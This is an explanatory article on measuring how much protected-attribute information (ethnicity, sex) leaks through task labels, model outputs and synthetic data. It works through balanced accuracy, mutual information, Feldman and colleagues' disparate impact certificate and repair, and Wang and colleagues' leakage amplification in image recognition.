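# Measuring how much information about protected attributes leaks through synthetic data and model predictions

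## What it means for data or a model to leak a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, race, sex or age, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Organisations often delete it from their files before analysing them or training a model. The deletion seldom removes the information, because other columns are correlated with the attribute. A surname or a postcode narrows down a person's ethnicity, and a list of the objects in a photograph can be a clue to the sex of the person in it. A dataset or a model *leaks* the attribute when someone who sees only the remaining material can guess it better than a suitable baseline would.

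The usual way to measure leakage is to train a classifier to guess the protected attribute. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) did this for tables of personal data in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did it for text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to images in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. The classifier is called an *attacker*, a term from security research, though in most of this work it stands for an auditor.

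### Three channels, one procedure

Information about a protected attribute, A, can leak through task labels, model outputs or synthetic records. A task label, Y, is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, such as whether a caseworker flagged an application. A model output, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), is the model's prediction of Y, either a decision or the score behind it. A synthetic record is a row, text or image that a generative model produces to stand in for real data.

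An attacker, f, is a function that takes in either labels, Y, or model outputs, Ŷ, and returns a guess at the protected attribute, A. To measure leakage through labels, an analyst collects pairs of Y and A for many people, trains f on some of the pairs, and scores its guesses on the rest. The held-out pairs matter because a flexible classifier can memorise its training pairs and score perfectly on them even when Y and A are unrelated. The analyst then compares the score with a baseline, often the score a guesser could get without seeing Y. To measure leakage through model outputs, the analyst repeats the procedure with Ŷ in place of Y and trains a new attacker. Wang and colleagues call the accuracy of the attacker on labels *dataset leakage* and that of the attacker on outputs *model leakage*.

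A synthetic row does not correspond to a real person, so leakage from synthetic data can mean two things. An attacker may try to infer which group an invented record portrays, or may learn from the whole synthetic table and then make guesses about real people. *RAPID* (Templ, Thees and Müller, 2026) describes the second kind of attacker, who trains a model on the released table alone and applies it to people whose *quasi-identifiers*, facts such as age and postcode, the attacker already knows. The model is trained on artificial pairs and tested on real ones.

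### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office holds files on 1,000 people, 800 from the ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. The task label marks the files that caseworkers flagged for a fraud check.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Minority | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Caseworkers flagged 20% of the majority and 60% of the minority. This is a strong association, but how strong the leakage appears depends on the score used to measure it.

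*Accuracy* is the share of guesses that are right. The majority outnumbers the minority among both the 280 flagged people (160 to 120) and the 720 unflagged people (640 to 80). The most accurate attacker therefore guesses "majority" for everyone and is right for 800 people, or 80%. An attacker who had never seen the flags would make the same guesses, so by this measure the flags leak nothing.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the success rates within each group, with every group weighted equally. The *balanced error rate* is one minus the balanced accuracy. With two groups, blind guessing gives one half on both measures. Suppose an attacker answers "minority" for flagged people and "majority" for everyone else. It is right for 120 of the 200 minority members (60%) and 640 of the 800 majority members (80%), so its balanced accuracy is 70% and its balanced error rate is 30%. Its plain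 accuracy is 76%, lower than the 80% it would get by ignoring the flags and always answering "majority". *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) writes accuracy as the average of the group rates weighted by group size, which here gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76. In the paper's own example, 1% of cases are positive, and a rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.990 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500.

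With more than two groups, balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies within each group, and chance accuracy is one divided by the number of groups. Feldman and colleagues instead compared each group separately with a default group because, they argued, legal thinking about discrimination compares two groups at a time.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits attackers that return a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. It is the probability that a randomly drawn minority member gets a higher "minority" score than a randomly drawn majority member, with ties counting one half. In the example, the only score is the flag. There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs. Only the minority member has a flag in 76,800 of them, and the two members are tied in 70,400. Counting half of the ties gives an AUC of (76,800 + 35,200) / 160,000 = 0.70. The AUC always equals the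 balanced accuracy when the score is yes-or-no, but the two can differ when the score can take more than two values.

*Mutual information* needs the notion of entropy, the uncertainty about A measured in bits:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Before anyone looks at the flags, the entropy of group membership is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits. Among flagged people the minority share is 120/280, or 43%, and the entropy is 0.985 bits. Among the unflagged the share is 80/720, or 11%, and the entropy is 0.503 bits. The average, weighted by the number of people in each column, is the conditional entropy:

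H(A | Y) = 0.28 × 0.985 + 0.72 × 0.503 = 0.638 bits

Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(A; Y) = H(A) − H(A | Y) = 0.722 − 0.638 = 0.084 bits

That is about 12% of the original uncertainty. Mutual information is zero only when A and Y are independent.

So the same table shows no leakage by accuracy, a balanced accuracy 20 points above chance, and 0.084 bits of mutual information. Flags are three times as common in the minority, but the majority is four times as large, so a flagged person's odds of belonging to the minority are 3 to 4. Accuracy changes only when the label changes the best guess about a person's group, and for that the caseworkers would have had to flag more than 160 minority members. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, which removes the majority's advantage in size. Mutual information reflects any change in the probability of belonging to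 the minority, here from 20% to 43% for flagged people and to 11% for everyone else, even when the best guess stays the same.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, explain the contrast by how many guesses an attacker gets. Scores based on the error rate describe an attacker who guesses once, while mutual information describes one who can keep guessing. They mention two programs that both have zero one-try leakage, although mutual information is zero for one and several bits for the other. An attacker might also want to find minority members rather than guess everyone's group. Minority members make up 43% of the flagged files, compared with 20% of the office as a whole. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of leakage when one group is much larger than the other.

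Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, cover these results with one formula. They define leakage as the gap in expected loss between the best predictor that ignores the observation and the best predictor that uses it. If the loss is the share of wrong guesses, the gap in the example is 20% − 20% = 0. If the loss is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true answer, the gap is 0.722 − 0.638 bits, which equals the mutual information.

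### Why a trained attacker gives a lower bound

The *Bayes-optimal attacker* is the best guesser possible for someone who knows the true joint distribution of A and Y. For plain accuracy it picks, for each value of Y, the group most common among people with that value. Its error, the *Bayes risk*, is

R* = 1 − Σ maxₐ P(A = a, Y = y), summed over the values of y

With a single yes-or-no label, there are only four possible rules, so all of them can be checked. In the example they score 80%, 76%, 24% and 20%, so the Bayes risk is 20%. Real data can't be checked this way, because even twenty yes-or-no labels have more than a million combinations, most of which no dataset contains, and nobody knows the true distribution of captions or résumés. An analyst instead trains a classifier and hopes it comes close to the best possible rule. The Bayes-optimal attacker could have used the classifier's rule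 too, so the classifier's true success rate can equal the optimum but never exceed it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat reported leakage as a lower bound.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a protected attribute does not leak, as Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets and, at the same time, to defeat an adversarial classifier trained to recover the tweet writer's race from the network's internal representation. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%, a result that alone would have suggested race no longer leaked. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%.

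The bound applies to the attacker's success over the whole population, so a score on a small test set can exceed the optimum by chance. Baygin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.348 to 0.933 for an accuracy of 0.700 over ten participants. Choosing the best of many attackers on the same held-out cases also inflates the score.

The attacker must also be trained to maximize the score that the analyst reports. An attacker trained for plain accuracy on the benefits files would learn to answer "majority" every time, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50% when 70% was possible. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this by training their attackers on equal numbers from each group, as did Wang and colleagues. If one attacker falls two points short of the best possible score and another falls six points short, the difference between their scores is off by four points and could be too high or too low. The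 difference between two lower bounds is therefore not itself a lower bound. Cherubin and colleagues show that no method can guarantee how close its estimate will be to the optimum on a finite sample.

### What a model's output can hold

A model computes Ŷ from an input X, say the application form. Any rule that guesses A from Ŷ could run on the form as well, by computing Ŷ first and then applying the rule. The best attacker on the input therefore does at least as well as the best attacker on the output. The general result is the *data-processing inequality*: if Ŷ depends on A only through X, then

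I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; X)

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* splits the information that X and Ŷ jointly hold about A in two ways:

I(A; X, Ŷ) = I(A; X) + I(A; Ŷ | X) = I(A; Ŷ) + I(A; X | Ŷ)

The term I(A; Ŷ | X) is zero because the output adds no information about A once X is known, and I(A; X | Ŷ) cannot be negative, so I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; X). The same reasoning applies to later processing steps. Turning a score into a yes-or-no decision can lose information about A but cannot add any, so auditing the decisions may reveal less leakage than auditing the scores.

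The labels set no such limit on what the output can reveal about ethnicity, because the model works from the form, which may hold a good deal about ethnicity that the caseworkers' flags did not reflect. Suppose a model trained on those flags reproduces every one of them and also flags 50 more minority members, so that it flags 160 majority and 170 minority members in total. It agrees with the caseworkers on 950 of the 1,000 files and would count as a good model. But the best guess for a flagged person is now that they belong to the minority. The accuracy of guessing ethnicity rises to 81%, balanced accuracy to 82.5%, and mutual information to 0.215 bits, more than two and a half times that of the labels. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in image recognition, where attackers recovered gender better from model outputs than from the true labels.

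The inequality applies to ideal attackers, and trained ones can appear to break it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text hold the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but anyone with less finds the plain text far easier to use. Processing can therefore create *usable* information even though it cannot create information. For example, a simple attacker may guess gender better from a model's list of scores than from millions of raw pixels. If measured leakage from the output exceeds measured leakage from the input, the attacker on the input was probably weak.

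### Group associations and facts about a person

The chain from A through X to Ŷ also assumes that the model has no other information about the person. If the training data included that person's own record, with their ethnicity, a model that memorised it could reveal A by a route that bypasses the form. The procedure for measuring this leakage looks the same as the one for the table of flags, but the leakage concerns what a release discloses about an individual rather than how strongly a group is associated with the data.

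The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, a technique that adds calibrated noise so that one person's presence barely changes what gets published. Kenny and colleagues used the protected figures to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from name and address. They found the predictions as accurate as those built on 2010 census data, and concluded that the protection might not be universal. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) argues in reply that such predictions are statistical inferences, like those drawn from medical research. Once studies have established that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can infer that his risk is raised, and the inference would be the same if he had never been in any study. A guess at ethnicity from name and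 address also relies on a statistical relationship, and may change if the person moves across the country.

In the benefits files, almost everything an attacker can infer about a flagged person comes from other people's records. Of the 280 people flagged, 120 belong to the minority, so a flagged person has a 42.9% chance of belonging to it. If one flagged minority member were removed from the files, an attacker using the remaining 999 people's records would still put that person's chance at 119 in 279, or 42.7%.

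The standard test for individual disclosure, described in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025), builds on this comparison. The analyst produces two releases, one with a person's data and one without, runs the same attack on that person in both, and repeats this for many people. The privacy loss is the gain in accuracy when the person is present. This test can reverse a conclusion about whether a model is vulnerable. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues judged a model for dosing the drug warfarin to be vulnerable because their attack beat guesses based on the unknown attribute's overall frequencies by 22%. However, the attack did only 3% better on people in the training data than on people outside it.

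Some researchers do not accept that inferences from population patterns are harmless. Templ and colleagues start from the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 definition, under which a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine a sensitive value more accurately than before. Under that definition, a release can disclose information about people who were never in the data. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, add that calling such inferences "science" is fair only if the attacker already knew the population pattern. If the attacker learned it from the model, then the model made the inference possible.

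The disagreement is partly about what "privacy" means, which measurement can't settle. When auditing for discrimination, the group association is itself what matters. If an auditor finds that fraud checks fall three times as often on one group as on another, that disparity is relevant whether or not anyone's record could be recovered.

### Choices that come before the measurement

An attacker can recover only the group categories that somebody recorded. Wang and colleagues treated gender as binary because the available annotations were binary. Elazar and Goldberg used race labels that were predicted from the location of a tweet's author and the words in the tweet. An attacker that recovers race from these tweets is partly recovering the rule that assigned the labels, which is why Elazar and Goldberg describe the dataset as an extreme case.

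The population also affects measured leakage. If the flag rates stay at 60% and 20% but the groups are equal in size, the best accuracy becomes 70% against a baseline of 50%, and mutual information becomes 0.125 bits. Balanced accuracy stays at 70%. The population can also make a test for individual disclosure unworkable. Snoke (2026) points out in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that when a dataset covers everyone, as a census nearly does, there is nobody outside it to compare with. Which inferences are acceptable then becomes a policy decision.

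Whether an attack appears to reveal a protected attribute can depend entirely on the baseline. In an example from Francis, an attacker guesses the sex of construction workers, 98% of whom are men, with 98% accuracy. The attack does no better than a baseline that takes this proportion into account, but it looks like a serious breach against a baseline of 50%.

The same thing happened with national census data. In 2021 John Abowd of the Census Bureau argued that an attacker who knew a person's age, sex and census block could infer their race and ethnicity from published 2010 census tables. The following year Francis showed that it worked better to guess that everyone in a block belonged to its majority group. In 2023 a revised analysis by Abowd and colleagues excluded people who belonged to their block's majority and reported that 95% of guesses were correct (the precision) for 0.3% of the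 population. The better baseline removed most of the apparent risk, but the risk to this small group was real.

Lastly, the analyst has to say what the attacker already knows. Jayaraman and Evans had attackers pick the 100 people in a Texas dataset who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. Attackers with 5,000 records from the same population to learn from were right 62% of the time using statistical guessing without the model, and 64% of the time using an attack that read the model's internal workings. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. Access to the model therefore helped little when the attacker had 5,000 records, but roughly doubled the success rate when the attacker had 50.

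## The disparate impact test: predicting group membership from the rest of the data

An employer can apply the same rule to every applicant and still turn away far more people from one group than from another. US law calls this *disparate impact*, distinct from *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that chose workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both correlated with race. Feldman and colleagues asked whether an outsider who can't see the decision rule could check for disparate impact by testing how well the other columns of a table predict the protected attribute.

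### The four-fifths rule

The usual numerical threshold for disparate impact comes from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978). It is based on *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants whom an employer hires or promotes. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of majority applicants, for example, the threshold for minority applicants is 40%.

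The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting has brought in an unusual pool of minority applicants. An employer can also defend a procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that it predicts job performance.

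Feldman and colleagues kept the ratio and dropped the exceptions. In their definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

P(selected | minority) / P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

with no test of statistical significance.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, found parts of the EEOC's regulations unlawful. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The opinion does not amend Title VII, the statute behind disparate-impact claims, or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The mathematics below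 would work with any other cut-off.

### From selection rates to prediction

Feldman and colleagues imagine that Alice makes decisions with a secret algorithm and Bob has to check them. Bob has a table with the protected attribute A, the remaining columns X, and the recorded decisions Y. Alice says she uses only X. Feldman and colleagues argue that if Bob cannot predict A from X, then no decision Alice computes from X can separate the groups by much.

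They call A *ε-predictable* from X if some function that guesses A from X has a balanced error rate (BER) of at most ε.

A table is *ε-fair* if no function can predict the protected attribute from the other columns with a balanced error of ε or less. Feldman and colleagues used balanced error instead of plain accuracy because they could relate it to the ratio of selection rates. The paper "FairGAN", which introduced a generator of synthetic tables, later adopted their definition.

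Their main theorem is that a table is (1/2 − β/8)-predictable if and only if it admits disparate impact, where β is the fraction of the minority selected. A table admits disparate impact if some rule based on X would have disparate impact, whether or not anyone uses that rule.

The proof turns a decision rule into an attacker and back again. Suppose a rule selects a share β of the minority and a share π of the majority, and has disparate impact. Then β/π ≤ 0.8, which is the same as π ≥ 1.25β. Bob can now guess "majority" for everyone the rule selects and "minority" for everyone it rejects. He is wrong about the selected minority members, a share β of their group, and about the rejected majority members, a share 1 − π of theirs. His balanced error is therefore

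BER = (β + 1 − π)/2 ≤ (β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8

For the other direction, start with an attacker whose balanced error is at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is now the share of the minority that the attacker mistakes for majority. Build a rule that selects everyone the attacker labels "majority". This rule selects a share β of the minority, and rearranging the formula for the error gives the share of the majority:

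π = 1 + β − 2·BER ≥ 1 + β − (1 − β/4) = 1.25β

So β/π ≤ 0.8, and the new rule has disparate impact. If the cut-off is τ instead of 0.8, the threshold becomes 1/2 − β(1/τ − 1)/2.

In the benefits office with 1,000 files, the favourable outcome is not being flagged for a fraud check, so "selected" means unflagged. Caseworkers left 40% of the minority and 80% of the majority unflagged, so the selection ratio is 0.5, well below 0.8. Since β is 0.4, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.4/8 = 0.45. Guessing ethnicity from the flags gives a balanced error of 0.30, which is below the threshold, as the theorem requires.

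The result depends on which outcome counts as selection. If caseworkers had flagged only 6% of the minority and 2% of the majority, minority members would still be three times as likely to face a fraud check. But the shares not flagged would be 94% and 98%, a ratio of 0.96, so the office would pass the four-fifths rule if not being flagged counted as selection.

### Why the bound becomes empty when few people are selected

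As β approaches zero, the threshold 1/2 − β/8 approaches one half, the error of blind guessing. At that limit, the theorem no longer distinguishes a table that leaks from one that does not. Suppose an employer hires 4% of minority applicants and 8% of majority applicants. The selection ratio is 0.5, the same as in the benefits office, but the threshold is now 0.495, and guessing group from the hiring decision gives an error of 0.48. In a small sample, Bob would struggle to distinguish that error from the 0.5 expected by chance.

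Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them, which lowers β. But doing so also lowers the selection ratio, so the company looks worse to anyone who can see the hiring figures, unless it can persuade a regulator that its recruiting produced an unusual applicant pool.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, take the problem to its extreme with a rule that rejects everyone, which has a balanced error of exactly one half. That rule's selection ratio is zero divided by zero, so a rule that selects 1% of the majority and nobody from the minority is a clearer illustration. Its selection ratio is zero, the worst possible, but guessing group from its decisions gives a balanced error of (0 + 0.99)/2 = 0.495. No fixed error below one half is high enough to rule out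 disparate impact.

Menon and Williamson show that a balanced error of ε or less implies a selection ratio of at most 2ε, whatever β is, so an error of 0.40 or less always means a breach of the four-fifths rule. In the benefits office, the error of 0.30 guarantees a ratio of at most 0.6, and the actual ratio is 0.5.

### Certifying a table

Feldman and colleagues wanted Bob to be able to *certify* a table, which means guaranteeing that no classifier that uses X would have disparate impact, even if it predicts an outcome other than Y. Bob trains a classifier to predict A with the lowest balanced error he can. He then estimates β from the recorded decisions and certifies the table if his error is above 1/2 − β/8. If he is unsure of β, he uses the lowest plausible value, which sets the highest threshold. Minimising balanced error exactly is computationally intractable, so they adapted a support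 vector machine, a standard classifier, by weighting mistakes by group size.

The guarantee assumes that Bob's classifier is the best possible, because a weaker one makes more errors, which can push a leaky table's error rate over the threshold.

Even with a perfect attacker, the guarantee would not hold for every rule, because β changes from rule to rule. Suppose the benefits office has recorded decisions that favour 40% of each group, so the threshold is 0.45. The only informative column is a tick-box, which 80 of the 800 majority members and 4 of the 200 minority members have ticked. The best attacker guesses "majority" for those with a tick and has a balanced error of (0.02 + 0.90)/2 = 0.46, which is above the threshold, so Bob certifies the table. But a rule that selected only people with a tick would select 10% of the majority and 2% of the minority, a ratio of 0.2. Bob's certificate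 is sound only for rules that select at least 40% of the minority.

According to Menon and Williamson, certification works when the auditor knows the actual error rates of a particular classifier. The comparison with 1/2 − β/8 is then exact, because β and the error come from the same classifier. But an auditor who knows those rates also knows both groups' selection rates, and could divide one by the other to get the disparate impact ratio directly.

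They propose a replacement that does not need β. It weights the two kinds of error unequally, and for a cut-off of 0.8 the score of a rule is

(5/9) × share of minority selected + (4/9) × share of majority rejected

A rule satisfies the four-fifths rule exactly when this score is at least 4/9, or 0.444. The tick-box rule scores 0.411, so it fails the new test. Menon and Williamson tried the score on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, with being over 25 as the protected attribute. They added varying amounts of noise to the training labels to produce models of different quality. The score agreed with the selection ratio for every model, as expected, because the two conditions are algebraically the same. The experiment does not show that training will find the worst rule a table allows.

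A table with many columns will also rarely pass this test. A rule that rejects everyone scores exactly 4/9, so the table passes only if no rule scores lower. This requires every combination of values in X to be at least four-fifths as common in the minority as in the majority.

Feldman and colleagues tested their certificate on three datasets: the German credit data, the Adult income data (48,842 people, with gender as the protected attribute), and the exam results of 118 firefighters from Ricci v. DeStefano, a 2009 Supreme Court case about promotions. They made 20 altered versions of each dataset, from slightly to fully repaired, and ran three kinds of classifier on all of them. Almost every time the balanced error was above the threshold, the classifier's selection ratio was above 0.8. Feldman and colleagues attributed the few exceptions, which were all very close to the threshold, to error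 in estimating β. This is decent evidence that the certificate works for ordinary classifiers. However, all three classifiers gave equal weight to favourable and unfavourable outcomes in training, which discourages very selective rules like the one based on the tick-box.

### Repairing a table

If a table fails, Alice can ask for a repaired version in which X no longer predicts A. Feldman and colleagues repair one numerical column at a time. They find each person's rank within their own group, then replace the person's value with the median of all the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values.

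The paper's example uses invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75 in both groups. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both move to 625. The order within each group stays the same, so Alice can still prefer stronger candidates to weaker ones, but she can no longer infer anyone's sex from the score.

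Alice can also choose a *partial repair*, which moves each value only a fraction λ of the way to the compromise, to preserve more of the information she needs. Feldman and colleagues measured how much of that information remained by *utility*, which is one minus the balanced error in predicting the original labels. On the Adult data, full repair reduced utility only from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, it reduced utility from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Repairing the Adult data for race and gender together reduced utility about as much as repairing it for only one of them, whichever caused the larger loss.

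They also reported better accuracy than three earlier methods at any given level of fairness. Some of that advantage may have come from their classifiers, since their logistic regression on unrepaired data was already fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier comparison.

The repair method works only on columns with a natural order, so the experiments excluded unordered categories, such as occupation. Repairing columns separately can also leave information in their combinations. For example, two test scores might rise together in the majority but move in opposite directions in the minority. Repair would give each score the same distribution in both groups, but someone with two high scores would still be more likely to belong to the majority.

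The repair also raises a legal difficulty because it changes each person's score according to their group. In the example, a woman who scored 500 would drop to about 438, while a man with the same score would rise to 625. In the Ricci case, a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because they had a disparate impact, and the Supreme Court held that doing so was disparate treatment of the majority. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any repair has to deal with the problem that correcting disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment.

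### From the table to an actual decision rule

The theorem is about rules that somebody could build from the columns. If Bob can predict ethnicity from the benefits files, then somebody could use them to build a rule with disparate impact, but Alice may not be using such a rule. Even if her files contain postcodes and surnames, she could choose whom to check by lottery, which would give every group the same selection rate on average. To find out whether her rule has disparate impact, Bob needs her decisions, from which he can calculate the selection ratio directly.

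A certificate also does not show that a rule is free of disparate impact if the rule uses information outside the table. An interviewer's impression of an applicant may reveal ethnicity even if nothing in X does. Alice could also secretly use the protected attribute itself, though Feldman and colleagues assume that she does not.

A balanced error rate measures only how closely the columns are associated with group membership, and a court would need other evidence to decide whether a disparate impact is lawful. The impact is lawful if the employer can show a business necessity for the practice. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, plaintiffs must also prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative with less impact was available.

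## Gender leakage in image recognition: labels compared with model predictions

In a 2019 computer vision conference paper, Wang and colleagues examined whether the outputs of a network trained to name the objects or actions in a photograph also reveal the gender of the person in it. They also asked whether these outputs reveal more about gender than the human-written labels do.

Researchers already knew that such networks could exaggerate a pattern in their training data. The imSitu dataset, a collection of photographs labelled with actions, shows women cooking twice as often as men, but models trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. In 2017 Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by counting how often each label and each gender occurred together. Their method required a model that predicted both gender and the label, and most recognition systems do not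 predict gender. Wang and colleagues replaced the counting with an attacker so they could test those systems too.

### From tweets to photographs

The idea of leakage came from Elazar and Goldberg, who trained their attackers on a network's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from a tweet before giving its answer. Chance accuracy was 50% in every test. When the network was trained to judge sentiment, with no attempt to hide race, an attacker recovered race with 64.5% accuracy. When it was trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, accuracy was 71.5%. On a second set of tweets, attackers recovered gender with 60.1% accuracy and age with 59.4%.

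Some of these results did not carry over to new data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). Their attacker on the ordinary network guessed gender with 56.8% accuracy on held-out tweets from the original collection, but only 50.9% on tweets by 100 new authors. For age, accuracy fell from 67.9% to about 51% or less on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. The attackers had mostly learned patterns specific to one collection. The study did not retest race, which had leaked more strongly.

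Elazar and Goldberg attacked a model's internal representation and compared the results with chance. Wang and colleagues attacked the model's final outputs instead. They also ran a second attack on the true labels, and used the amount of information about gender that the labels already contain as their baseline.

### Dataset leakage, model leakage and accuracy matching

Let Aᵢ be the gender of the person in image i, Yᵢ the image's true labels and Ŷᵢ the model's outputs. Over n test images, *dataset leakage* is the share for which an attacker f guesses gender correctly from the labels:

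λ_D = (1/n) Σ 1[f(Yᵢ) = Aᵢ]

The term 1[·] equals one for a correct guess and zero for a wrong one. *Model leakage* is the same share for a second attacker, f′, trained on the outputs:

λ_M = (1/n) Σ 1[f′(Ŷᵢ) = Aᵢ]

Subtracting one from the other directly would mislead, because the labels are correct and the model makes mistakes. Random mistakes blur the connection between objects and gender, so a poor model could seem to leak little just because it is poor. Wang and colleagues therefore flip true labels at random until the damaged labels are only as accurate as the model's predictions. If r(Yᵢ, a) stands for labels damaged until they reach performance a, the adjusted dataset leakage is

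λ_D(a) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(r(Yᵢ, a)) = Aᵢ]

and *leakage amplification* is

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

Wang and colleagues called Δ "bias amplification", a name that also covers measures based on counting.

They measured performance by the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are true) with recall (the share of true labels that the model predicts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

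Plain accuracy would favour a model that never predicted any object, because most objects are absent from most photographs.

An invented example shows what the adjustment does. A dataset has 1,000 photographs of women, 600 of which contain a handbag, and 1,000 of men, 200 of which do. An attacker who answers "woman" for every photograph labelled "handbag" and "man" for the rest is right for 600 women and 800 men, so dataset leakage is 70%. A model finds 640 of the 800 handbags and wrongly reports handbags in another 240 photographs. Its precision is 73%, its recall is 80% and its F1 score is 0.76. Flipping each true label with a probability of 20% produces the same F1 score on average. About 560 women and 320 men then have a handbag label, and the attacker's accuracy falls to 62%.

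Amplification then depends on where the model makes its mistakes:

- If the mistakes are random, the model also leaks 62%, and amplification is zero. Without the adjustment, the model would seem to have reduced leakage by 8 points.
- If all the imaginary handbags are in photographs of women and all the missed ones are in photographs of men, the model reports handbags for 840 women and 40 men. Model leakage is 90%, and amplification is 28 points.
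- If the mistakes fall the other way round, the model reports 440 handbags for each gender. Model leakage is 50%, and amplification is −12 points.

### The results on COCO and imSitu

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Wang and colleagues kept the photographs that contained people, dropped the label "person" and took each person's gender from the captions. This gave them 22,826 images for training and 5,473 for testing. They also used 24,301 training images and 7,669 test images from imSitu, where each image has one action label.

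Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network already trained on a large general image collection. They replaced its last layer and trained it to recognise the objects or the actions. The attackers were four-layer neural networks. The COCO training images showed 16,225 men and 6,601 women, but the attackers were given equal numbers of each, so chance accuracy was 50%.

From the true COCO labels, the attacker guessed gender correctly for 67.72% of the images. From the model's outputs, it reached 70.46%. The model's F1 score was 53.75%, and labels damaged to that level leaked 60.53%. Leakage amplification on COCO was therefore

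Δ = 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 percentage points

The same calculation gave 76.93 − 56.46 = 20.47 points on imSitu. Models that also had to predict gender amplified leakage slightly more, by 12.85 points on COCO and 21.85 on imSitu.

Most of the COCO figure comes from the adjustment. The model's outputs leaked only 2.74 points more than the undamaged labels, and damaging the labels lowered their leakage by the other 7.19 points. On imSitu, the adjustment accounts for 11.80 of the 20.47 points. Wang and colleagues found that the labels' leakage fell roughly in a straight line as they lowered the F1 score, so a model with a lower F1 score is compared with a lower baseline. The undamaged COCO labels leaked 17.72 points more than chance. Multiplying that by the F1 score of 53.75% gives 9.5 points, which would put the damaged labels at 59.5%, close to the measured 60.53%.

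### Balancing the data

An obvious remedy is to train on data in which men and women appear equally often with every label. Wang and colleagues removed images from both datasets until neither gender occurred with any label more than α times as often as the other. They tried α values of 3, 2 and 1, but the lowest they could reach on COCO was 1.08. The table compares the full datasets with the most balanced versions.

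| | Leakage from true labels (%) | Leakage from model outputs (%) | Model's F1 (%) | Leakage from labels at that F1 (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, full | 67.72 | 70.46 | 53.75 | 60.53 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 63.22 | 42.89 | 52.85 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, full | 68.26 | 76.93 | 40.11 | 56.46 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 74.83 | 33.94 | 53.20 | 21.63 |

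In the balanced COCO data, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, with leakage of 53.15%. Amplification was still 10.37 points, 0.44 points higher than before. That increase is too small to interpret, since Wang and colleagues give a margin of ±1.11 points for model leakage on this split. They concluded that balancing labels does not meaningfully reduce amplification.

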